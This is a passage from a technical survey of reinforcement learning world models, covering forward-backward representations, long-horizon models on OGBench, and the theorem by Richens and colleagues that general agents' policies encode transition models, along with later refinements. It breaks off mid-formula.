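*Forward-backward representations* remove the need to choose features and policies by hand. The agent learns a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list z of d numbers, together with two networks, F and B. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, it trains them so that

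$$F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(g)\approx\frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,g)}{\rho(g)}$$

M is the expected discounted number of future visits to state g if the agent takes action a and then follows policy z, and ρ(g) is how common g is in the data. Up to a constant factor, this is the ratio that contrastive learning estimates, but for every policy in the family instead of only the behaviour in the data. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the loss that the training minimises:

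$$\mathbb E\bigl[\bigl(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(g)-\gamma\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^{\top}\bar B(g)\bigr)^2\bigr]-2\,\mathbb E\bigl[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\bigr]$$

Here g is a random state from the data, and the bars mark older copies of the networks. The first term makes the score for g consistent from one step to the next. The second raises the score of the state that came next.

For a new reward function r, the agent averages r(g)B(g) over stored states g and uses the result, z_r, as the policy label. The value of an action for this reward under policy z is F(s,a,z)·z_r. Each policy z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z, so policy z_r is greedy with respect to its own values for r. If the two networks fit exactly, policy z_r is therefore optimal for r, and the agent has found it without further training. To reach a single goal g, the agent can use B(g) as the label.

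In practice the fit is never exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out a circular dependency, in which F determines the policies and the policies determine which future visits F has to predict. The size of d is another limit. If an observer used F and B to recover a transition table for 1,000 rooms, and d were 50, at most 50 rows of that table could be linearly independent. The rest would be weighted combinations of them, even if in reality every action led to a different room.

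The best-known systems of this kind control humanoid bodies. *OMG* (2026) describes two of them, Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero, which can imitate a motion or reach a goal without training for that task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tests Meta Motivo on poses such as a push-up and a handstand.

In *Temporal Difference Flows*, Farebrother and colleagues trained forward-backward policies for 22 tasks, then let the agent compare 256 policies at every step and follow the one with the highest estimated value. Performance fell on average when the estimates came from F and B, but rose by about 30% when they came from a temporal difference flow trained on the same policies. So the family contained better policies than the one z_r selected, but the predictions stored in F and B weren't accurate enough to find them.

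A forward-backward agent can make predictions for every policy in its family, but a policy outside that family, such as flipping a coin in the Hall, generally has no label z. The same restriction applies to *BeJEPA* (2026), described in its title as a "behavior world model" for humanoids. Its predictor compresses repeated steps under one goal-conditioned policy into a single list of features. The predictor isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it approximates the result of following a policy rather than the transition function.

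### One-step and long-horizon models on OGBench

Many recent comparisons use *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tasks for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data alone. Its 85 datasets include tasks such as guiding a simulated ant or humanoid through a maze and moving cubes with a robot arm. The results can help show how much the freedom of a one-step model helps an agent.

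*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* gives a gamma-model two more inputs, the policy and the discount factor. The policies are goal-conditioned, so a plan is a sequence of sub-goals. The planner proposes several hundred sequences and, for each one, samples where the first policy would take the agent, where the second would take it from there, and so on. It picks the sequence with the highest value. The agent takes the first action and then follows the policy for the first sub-goal, planning again from later states as needed. The planner can evaluate combinations of policies that the agent has never tried, but only if each policy belongs to the family the model was trained on.

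On long tasks, this planner improved success rates by 201% on average compared with planning single actions using a one-step model of the same design. It did 89% better than choosing the best single policy at each step. With four cubes, it succeeded in 67% of attempts, against 9% for SHARSA, a strong method that learns to set sub-goals during training. With three cubes, the planner raised the success rate of contrastive policies from 1% to 73%.

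Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, bring back the explicit horizon of temporal difference models. Their network samples the state exactly n steps ahead under the agent's current policy. For n = 1, it learns from the real next state, so it is an ordinary one-step model that doesn't depend on the policy. For larger n, it learns from its own prediction of the state n − 1 steps after that next state. They used the network to train value functions on versions of the OGBench tasks with ordinary rewards, and compared the results with those of the same method using other sources of future states. The table shows average success rates in percent.

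| Source of future states | 50 standard tasks | 25 tasks with noisy data | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| One-step model, chained | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Gamma-model | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| Universal horizon model | 55 | 39 | 22 |

On average, long-horizon prediction helps most on long tasks, where errors in the chained one-step model have the most time to build up. But the universal horizon model did worse than other methods on some tasks. In the largest humanoid maze, it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 46% for the method that used recorded trajectories. On a task in which an ant plays football, it succeeded in 26%, compared with 47% for the one-step model. Chung and colleagues conclude from the humanoid maze that learning an accurate model is still difficult in large, high-dimensional environments.

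Some of the strongest results come from agents that don't predict anything when they act. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on a large maze. A form of imitation learning did best, at 71%, while contrastive learning reached 33%. Imitation with hindsight goals works much like the goal-conditioned method that Pinon and colleagues used on their locks. Like contrastive learning, this kind of imitation is limited because it trains only on starts and goals that occur in the same recording.

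In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) use a gamma-model to fill this gap. They train it on short recordings that cross at most four cells of a maze. Because its updates pass predictions from one state to the next, the model learns to predict states that an agent could reach by following one recording and then another. It then generates distant states, which serve as extra goals for training an imitation policy.

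Across four mazes, the average success rate rose from 31% to 79%, and in the largest maze it rose from 0% to 54%. Extra goals from a chained one-step model gave an average of only 46%, and an ordinary temporal difference flow gave 45%. The gain came from a new training rule that mixes real later states from the recordings with the model's own samples. With camera images instead of coordinates, the method reached 56%, compared with 69% for HIQL, which learns to set sub-goals. In every case, the gamma-model was needed only for training, and the finished agent was just a policy.

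## What a policy alone reveals about its environment

Some of the agents in the previous section keep no values once training ends. An imitation policy, for example, maps a state and a goal directly to an action. Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that P-learning doesn't cover model-free agents that learn no Q-values, so it can't recover the dynamics from such an agent. An observer then has only the agent's choices, which reveal less than values because they show which action is better but not by how much.

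### One goal

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer can learn from the optimal policy for a single goal. Their observer knows the reward function, the number of states n and the number of actions m, but nothing about the dynamics, and so treats every possible transition function as equally likely (a uniform prior). The observer then learns which policy is optimal, that is, the best action in each state. They prove that this provides exactly

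$$I(\text{environment};\text{policy})=n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

Each bit halves the volume of environments that are still possible. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. It also holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or, with a minor condition, total reward over a fixed number of steps.

The proof uses a symmetry between actions. In a world of three rooms, suppose one policy always goes left, and a second policy differs only in the Hall, where it goes right. Any environment can be changed by swapping the effects of the two actions in the Hall, so that "right" does what "left" did before. The second policy moves through the new environment exactly as the first moved through the old one, and earns the same reward. Every other policy also has a counterpart that does equally well after the swap, so the second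 policy is optimal in the new environment whenever the first was optimal in the old one.

The swap only exchanges some of the numbers that describe the environment, so it doesn't change volumes, and the two policies are therefore optimal in equal volumes of environments. The same argument works for any pair of policies. There are mⁿ policies, so each is optimal in a fraction 1/mⁿ of the volume, and learning which one is optimal gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

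This assumes that ties between policies are rare. Harwood and colleagues prove this using the difference in value between two policies, which is a smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The difference isn't zero everywhere, because there is an environment in which the first policy does better. In that environment, the first policy's action in a state where the two disagree leads straight to the state with the highest reward, while every other action, in any state, leads to a random state.

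The three-room example is one of the rare exceptions. In the Lab, both actions have the same effect, and the same is true in the Store, so four of the eight policies are optimal when the reward is at the Lab. A randomly drawn environment would have such a tie with probability zero.

### Three bits and twelve numbers

With three rooms and two actions, the optimal policy provides 3 bits, one for each room. A general environment of this size has 12 free parameters, because each of the six combinations of room and action has three probabilities for the next room, which must sum to 1. The observer would need infinitely many bits to specify these parameters exactly, and about 34 bits even to place each one in a window 0.1 wide.

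The 3 bits also depend on what the observer knows beforehand. As the first section showed, an observer who already knows everything about the three rooms except how often the door opens learns nothing from the policy. Harwood and colleagues show that their result holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, and that under any other prior an observer can gain at most n log₂ m bits.

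The same reasoning limits what several goals can reveal. An agent with k reward functions has one of mⁿ policies for each, so there are at most (mⁿ)ᵏ combinations. Learning which combination is optimal sorts the possible environments into at most that many groups. Harwood and colleagues prove that finding out which of N groups an environment belongs to provides at most log₂ N bits. The gain from k policies is therefore at most

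$$\log_2\,(m^n)^k=k\,n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

It can be much less, for instance when two goals always have the same optimal policy.

In the three-room case, policies for three goals provide at most 9 bits, and reaching 34 bits would take at least 12 goals. By contrast, exact values for almost any two reward functions determine all 12 numbers exactly.

These limits apply to optimal, memoryless agents whose rewards depend only on the state. They don't cover goals that require a particular sequence of actions and states. In such a sequence the agent can face the same uncertain transition many times, so its choices can reveal how likely that transition is.

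### Goals made of sub-goals

Richens and colleagues use goals of this kind to prove that a sufficiently general agent's policy approximately determines the whole transition function. (The conference version of their paper is titled *General agents need world models*.) They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and dynamics that stay the same over time. They also assume that the agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other, though it may need luck. The three-room example meets all these conditions.

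The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of such sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. For example, the agent might have to go left in the Hall eventually, and then be in the Lab at the next step. If it goes left and the door sticks, it fails the whole goal, so its best chance of success is 0.3. If the goal were just to reach the Lab eventually, the agent could keep trying the door and would succeed with probability 1, however rarely the door opened.

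A *composite goal* is a set of several sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it achieves any of them. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the same but start with the living room. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

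$$\Pr(\text{success under }\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\text{success under }\pi')$$

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible chance of success is 0.3, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.27. The theorem assumes that the agent meets the corresponding bound for every composite goal of depth up to n. It also assumes a deterministic policy, which may depend on the goal and the whole history.

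Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the goal depth, not the number of states. For the sticking door, with P = 0.3, the bound is:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.097 |
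| 501 | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.092 |

Greater depth makes the estimate more accurate. The failure rate δ affects accuracy surprisingly little, given that an agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent.

### Betting on the sticking door

The proof is a procedure in which an observer gives the agent a carefully chosen goal, looks only at its first action, and repeats this with other goals.

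Suppose the agent starts in the Store, where both actions lead to the Hall, and the observer wants to find the probability that "left" leads from the Hall to the Lab. The observer picks a number k and gives the agent a composite goal with two options:

- Go left now. Then go left in the Hall 10 times in total, and arrive in the Lab *at most k* times.
- Go right now. Then go left in the Hall 10 times in total, and arrive in the Lab *more than k* times.

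The first action has no effect on where the agent goes, but it commits the agent to one of two bets. The agent can't influence the result afterwards, because the number of times the door opens in 10 tries follows a binomial distribution. So it must pick the more likely bet to have the best chance of winning.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
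| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

An optimal agent goes right for k up to 2 and left from 3 on. The switching point is the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of the average, 10P. Dividing it by the number of tries gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. This matches the true probability exactly only by coincidence, since the agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.259 and 0.355. More tries would narrow that range. One version of the procedure subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which gives 0.25.

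For other environments, Richens and colleagues have to show that the binomial probabilities are the best the agent can achieve. They first imagine giving the agent an extra action that returns it instantly to the Hall from anywhere. Having this action can't lower the agent's best chance, and it makes that chance binomial, because the agent still can't influence the door. They then show that the agent can do equally well without the extra action. With some luck it can get from any state to any other, and it has unlimited time between tries, so it will eventually return to the Hall with probability 1.

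Each question has only two useful answers, so it provides at most one bit. The observer can go through the values of k in order or, more quickly, halve the range with each question, so that four questions are enough for 10 tries. Repeating this for each room, action and next room gives the whole transition function.

The agent therefore doesn't need to be good at every composite goal, even though the theorem assumes it is. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof uses only a tiny fraction of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) puts the number used on the order of n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the three rooms, with 10 questions for each of the 18 combinations, that would be 180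 goals. These goals are long, though. A single bet on 10 tries, written out as a list of sequences, has 1,024 entries, one for each possible order of successes and failures.

### Agents that sometimes bet badly

An agent with a failure rate above 0 may sometimes pick the less likely bet, but only if the two bets are close enough. If it goes left, the chance of at most k successes must be at least 1 − δ times the chance of more than k. Going right implies the reverse. It follows that if X is the number of successes and k* is the smallest k for which the agent goes left, then

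$$\Pr(X\le k^*)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(X\ge k^*)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

With δ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.474. The agent must then go right when k is 2 and left when k is 3, because the other bet has a chance of only 0.383 in the first case and 0.350 in the second. It therefore switches at the same point as an optimal agent, as it would for any δ below about 0.38. With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is only 0.091, so the agent could first go left anywhere from k = 1 to k = 5, and the estimate would be between 0.1 and 0.5.

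Richens and colleagues turn this into a general bound using the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The probability that a random number is t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit holds below the average. The switching point is therefore at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average number of successes, which is about 1.05 when δ is 0.1 and about 3.16 when it is 0.9. With N tries, one standard deviation in the fraction of successes is √(P(1 − P)/N). Each try takes two sub-goals, and the first action adds one more, so N tries correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in Theorem 1.

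For small δ and large n, they also derive a sharper approximate result, in which the error has one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n. If a transition is certain or impossible, the error is zero at any depth. For example, going right in the Hall never leads to the Lab, so a bet on at most 0 successes is certain to win and a bet on more than 0 is certain to lose. Any agent with δ below 1 must choose the first bet.

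Even a failure rate of 0.9 is demanding if the agent must keep to it on every goal. A depth of 501 allows 250 tries, in which the door opens 75 times on average. If the agent bet on at most 50 successes, it would win less than once in a thousand attempts, while the other bet would almost always win, so its failure rate on that goal would be above 0.999. An agent that stays below 0.9 on all such goals must therefore be sensitive to the door's probability, at least roughly.

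### Why immediate goals are not enough

Goal depth matters because the agent has to compare the door's successes with its failures. An agent that only has goals for the next step, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*, never has to make this comparison. For each set of states, it picks the action most likely to land in that set at the next step. They show in Theorem 2 that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no bound on any single transition probability, other than that it is between 0 and 1.

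The proof constructs environments in which all actions have the same effect. Every policy is then optimal for every immediate goal, whatever transition probabilities the actions share. Any choices the observer sees could therefore have come from an environment in which "left" leads to the Lab with probability 0, 1 or anything in between.

With gamma at 0, the agent's values are the transition probabilities themselves, so an observer who could see the values would know the dynamics completely. The policy shows only which action has the largest value, and an observer who sees only the agent's choices may be unable to bound any transition probability.

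This is consistent with the result of Harwood and colleagues, which also covers an agent that maximises reward over a single step, as long as it might start in any state. In the three-room case, this agent's policy still provides 3 bits, but they are about how pairs of actions compare. When the agent goes left, the observer learns that "left" is at least as likely as "right" to lead to the Lab, which rules out half of the possible environments but doesn't rule out any value for either probability on its own.

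A goal with a single try at the door avoids this limit. Suppose the agent must either go left now and then fail at the door, or go right now and then succeed at it. This goal has depth 3. If an optimal agent goes left, the door opens at most half the time. If δ is 0.1, the same choice shows that the probability is at most about 0.53. Because both options involve the same door, the choice bounds its probability even if actions tie.

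### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, gathered by choosing actions at random. For each amount of experience, they trained 10 agents, each on different data.

They tested these agents with simpler goals than the ones in the proof. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. A run has only one order, so each goal has just two sequences. The agent's choice on the first goal shows which outcome is more likely. The observer then fixes a long run of that outcome and varies the length of the other run.

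In the door example, the observer could hold one sequence fixed at 10 failures in a row (probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.0282). Two successes in a row are more likely than that (0.09), but three are slightly less likely (0.027), so the agent switches to the run of failures at three. The observer takes 2.5 as the point where the two runs would be equally likely and solves P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰ to estimate the probability of success, P, at about 0.276. Richens and colleagues had weaker guarantees for this method than for the original one, but Cifuentes later proved that goals with just two sequences can give an error that shrinks like log n/n.

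The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of the agents:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience helps in every row, but greater depth helps little beyond 50, probably because the questions recover what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. An agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times on average, and longer goals can't correct estimates based on so little data.

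All the agents violated the theorem's assumption, because each had a failure rate of 1 on some goals. But even a small error in an agent's beliefs can produce a failure rate this high when the goal is long. Suppose an agent believes that the door opens with probability 0.25, when the true probability is 0.3, and must choose between 120 successes in a row and 500 failures in a row. It picks the failures, although the successes are about 500 trillion times as likely, so its failure rate on this goal is almost 1.

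Richens and colleagues therefore also looked at the average failure rate. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same scaling as in Theorem 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* later proved a version of the theorem for average failure rates. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) drop the single failure rate for all goals and certify transitions one at a time.

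The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its data and answered every question by comparing the two runs under that model. The observer had no access to the model, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model from choices alone, even when an agent fails badly on individual goals. Because the agents were already known to have models, the experiment does not test whether model-free agents contain world models.

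### The third problem in a set of three

Richens and colleagues place their result alongside two older problems. Each involves an environment, a goal and a policy, and the task is to find one of them from the other two:

| Problem | Given | To find |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | environment and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | environment and policy | goal |
| Recovering a world model | goal and policy | environment |

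In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who sees an agent act optimally in one environment usually can't identify its reward function exactly, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The observer may be able to identify it by watching the agent in several environments. The third problem is similarly ambiguous because one policy fits many environments, so the observer needs policies for several goals.

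According to Richens and colleagues, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" proves a much weaker result than its title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible (in the sense of minimising entropy) must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret the policy itself as the model because it assigns an action to each state. But a policy that takes the same action in every state would also qualify, even though it is useless for prediction. Theorem 1 concerns a model that predicts what each action will do, and it bounds the error of those predictions.

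Decision theorists have also long inferred beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain rationality axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. These beliefs need not be true. An observer could even find beliefs and a utility function that fit an agent acting at random, for instance by supposing it is indifferent between all outcomes. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which it could not do with badly wrong beliefs about the bets.

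Its proof can be adapted to recover the agent's beliefs as well. If we assume only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, we can recover that model from its answers to the same questions, with the same error bound. For the agent that takes the door's probability to be 0.25, we would then recover 0.25, not 0.3.

### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. An agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks must have learned a world model, and it needs a more accurate model to get better at these tasks or handle longer ones. They think this removes a main reason to prefer model-free methods, which is to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. They recommend that researchers concentrate on learning good world models directly.

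They draw three other conclusions. If a domain is too complex or unpredictable for anyone to learn an accurate model of it, no agent can be sure of generalising to long tasks there without further learning. People could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans, even in an environment they don't understand well. And a small set of simple goals is enough to force an agent to learn the dynamics, so training on those goals could in principle give it the knowledge it needs for any other goal in the same environment.

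"Model-free" usually describes the training algorithm, but the phrase "no model-free path" is accurate only if the term describes what the finished agent encodes. An agent that learned to bet well by Q-learning, with the goal and the history of successes as part of its input, would have acquired an implicit model through model-free training. The theorem also doesn't show that building an explicit model is a faster or more efficient way to get there. Evidence on that question comes from comparisons of algorithms such as MR.Q and DreamerV3, and it has been mixed.

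The conclusion also depends on what counts as a general agent. An agent could eventually reach any of the three rooms with certainty, from any starting point, without encoding anything about the door except that it sometimes opens. It needs the 0.3 probability only for goals where it can fail permanently or must weigh one risk against another.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their proof covers only environments the agent observes fully, a restriction that Cifuentes later removed. The proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else. The paper also makes no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. Their procedure can miss an agent's model if, for example, the agent has learned the dynamics accurately but plans so badly that it loses most of its bets. The theorem would then not guarantee that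 an observer could recover any of the model from the agent's choices, although someone who examined the agent's internals might still find it.

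## Testing the premises of the argument from generality

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem, so any dispute about it has to concern its premises. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every composite goal up to some depth, never chooses at random, and always sees the full state, and that its environment never changes. Hardly any real agent meets all four conditions. Several researchers have since tried to weaken them, and doing so usually changes the conclusion.

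### Goals that amount to questions

Harwood and colleagues accept the theorem but think its class of goals "feels unnatural". The goals have to be written in a formal language called Linear Temporal Logic, and they point out that succeeding at these goals is equivalent to modelling individual transition probabilities. If the goals effectively test knowledge of the dynamics, it isn't very surprising that success at them reveals the dynamics.

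Richens and colleagues defend the goals with the example of a maintenance robot. It can repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all work, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the two chances of success. As stated, the example doesn't quite work, because the robot has unlimited time and, in the environments that the theorem covers, could always find an engineer eventually.

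A deadline fixes this. Suppose the agent in the Hall must get a parcel to the Lab by a certain time. It can try the sticking door as many times as the deadline allows, or use a courier who arrives on time with probability 0.5. One try at the door succeeds with probability 0.3 and two tries with probability 0.51, so the agent should use the courier if it has time for only one try and the door if it has time for two. An observer who sees both choices and knows the courier's record can infer that the door opens with a probability between 0.293 and 0.5. Choices about everyday goals can therefore reveal the same kind of information as choices about the artificial ones, though each choice reveals less. The robot's choice would reveal even less, since it depends on the product of all the probabilities in the repair.

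Cifuentes replies differently, by simplifying the artificial goals. Each bet in the original proof covers many sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences, like the choice between a run of successes and a run of failures in Richens and colleagues' experiment. If p is the probability that the door opens, the best possible chances of r successes in a row and s failures in a row are p^r and (1 − p)^s, and the agent's first action shows which it treats as larger.

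Suppose the agent is optimal and p is at most 1/2. (One question, with r and s both 1, settles whether it is. If not, success and failure swap roles.) Taking logarithms gives

$$p^r\ge(1-p)^s\iff\frac rs\le\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log p}$$

The fraction on the right rises steadily with p, from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1/2, so each choice shows whether the fraction is above or below r/s. For the sticking door, the fraction is about 0.296. If s is 10, the agent switches between 2 and 3 successes, so the fraction lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and p between 0.245 and 0.302. If s is 100, the agent switches between 29 and 30 successes, so p lies between 0.297 and 0.302.

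With runs of up to n failures, the observer can locate the fraction to within 1/n. The logarithm in the error comes from converting the fraction back to p. When p is small, the fraction changes slowly with p, so the same interval covers a wider range of probabilities. Cifuentes deals with this by first asking the agent to compare one success with n failures in a row. If the agent picks the failures, then

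$$p\le(1-p)^n\le e^{-np}$$

which is possible only if p is at most about log n/n, and the observer can estimate it as 0. If the agent picks the success, p is at least 1/(n + 1), and the interval for p is then no wider than 2 log(n + 1)/n. The error is of order log n/n in both cases.

The result also holds for agents with a failure rate δ below 1/2. Such an agent can pick the less likely run only if that run is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Each additional success at the door multiplies the chance by 0.3, so when δ is 0.1, the two runs are rarely close enough in likelihood for the agent to make a mistake.

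The new error bound shrinks as log n/n, faster than the original's 1/√n, but it isn't always tighter. With 250 tries and an optimal agent, it limits the error to 0.044, while the original bound gives 0.029 for the sticking door. The simpler goals are also almost impossible to achieve. The door fails 100 times in a row with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an agent could never learn from practice which run is the better bet. In the original goals, the better bet wins at least about half the time. Cifuentes has made the goals much shorter, but each still concerns a single transition, so this only partly answers the objection of Harwood and colleagues.

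### Uneven competence

Lu and colleagues object to the assumption that a single failure rate covers every goal. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current state and the goal, without using the history. They prove that if a deterministic Markov policy isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the policy exceeds that rate.

That restriction matters for a goal such as going left in the Hall and later going right in the Hall. Any agent that remembers what it has done can achieve this with certainty, but a deterministic Markov policy always fails, however much its designers know about the door, because it takes the same action every time it is in the Hall. The result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth and allows the agent to use its history.

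Still, agents with memory face a similar difficulty, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible chance of success at each of 20 independent stages achieves only 12% of the best possible chance for the whole task. A trained agent seems unlikely to stay within one low failure rate on every long goal.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They use goals whose best success rate depends only on the probability of that transition. For the sticking door, the agent might choose between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. With 10 tries, 3 successes are more likely than 2 and also more likely than 4, so an optimal agent's choices show that p lies between 3/11 and 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.318. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate δ below 1/2 on these goals, they prove that

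$$|\hat P-P|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

Here n is the number of tries. The first term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the second doesn't shrink. With 1,000 tries, 300 successes are almost as likely as 301, and 290 are almost as likely as 291. An agent that is allowed small shortfalls can therefore switch anywhere in a range whose width, as a share of the tries, stays the same as n grows. The table compares the two bounds for the sticking door at the same number of tries.

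| Tries | Failure rate δ | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The newer bound is much tighter for agents that are nearly optimal at the chosen goals, but looser for less reliable agents on long goals.

Another limitation is that the procedure for checking whether the bound applies to a transition needs the transition's true probability as an input. It certifies the transition if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability and the assumed failure rate. Lu and colleagues respond that a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements can often supply the probability, that only the check requires it, and that they aim to audit an agent rather than to discover how its environment works. They also argue that some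 outside check is necessary, because a model that fits an agent's choices may still be wrong about the environment.

This is a reasonable defence of the procedure as an audit, but it means that an observer can't learn anything new about a transition from its certification. It also makes one of their experiments less informative than it looks. In a random environment with 20 states, the recovered probabilities were more accurate for certified transitions than for uncertified ones. A difference in that direction was almost guaranteed, because the procedure certifies a transition only if the true probability fits the agent's choices.

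A second experiment, in a 625-cell maze, tested whether certification predicts success. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones. As in the experiment of Richens and colleagues, the agents planned with an explicit model, so the results aren't evidence about model-free agents.

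### Average instead of worst-case failure

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi keeps the original bets but requires only a low failure rate on average. The argument starts from a lemma about a single choice. Suppose two options succeed with probabilities u₁ and u₂, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its failure rate on that choice is

$$\delta=w\,\frac{|u_1-u_2|}{\max(u_1,u_2)}$$

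If exactly one of the two bets must win, the probabilities sum to 1. Each is then the same distance m from 1/2, and the formula becomes

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

In 10 tries at the door, the chance of more than 2 successes is 0.617. An agent that makes the wrong bet 20% of the time at this threshold has a failure rate of only 0.076. The chance of more than 0 successes is 0.972, and an agent that is wrong equally often at that threshold has a failure rate of 0.194. An agent with a low average failure rate must therefore get the lopsided bets mostly right. It can still get the close bets wrong, but their thresholds are all near the true average number of successes, so those mistakes change the estimate little.

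Let δ̄ be the average failure rate over all transitions and all thresholds from 0 to n, where n is again the number of tries. To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent bets on "more than k", subtracts a half and divides by n. For any cut-off γ between 0 and 1/2, the average error then satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat P-P|\le2\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\;\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}+\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\,\bar\delta+O(1/n)$$

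The cut-off separates close bets from lopsided ones. The first term allows for any behaviour on the close bets. Their number grows only like √n, so their effect on the estimate shrinks as n grows. The second term covers mistakes on the lopsided bets.

This version drops two premises, since it also allows the agent to choose at random. But its guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because it averages over every possible transition, including those that never happen. After any action, the probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so in an environment with 1,000 states they average 0.001. An observer who guessed 0 for every transition would therefore have an average error of only 0.001. An agent that always bet on few successes would also have an average failure rate of about 0.001, without encoding anything about which states follow which. In large environments, the guarantee is informative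 only when the average failure rate is extremely low, unless the tests concentrate on transitions that occur.

### Random choices

The original theorem assumes a deterministic policy, but many standard algorithms train agents that choose at random. Cifuentes extends the worst-case version to these agents if δ is below 1/2. For each threshold, the observer checks which bet the agent makes with the higher probability, and the estimate comes from the point where this changes. With n tries, the error is at most

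$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

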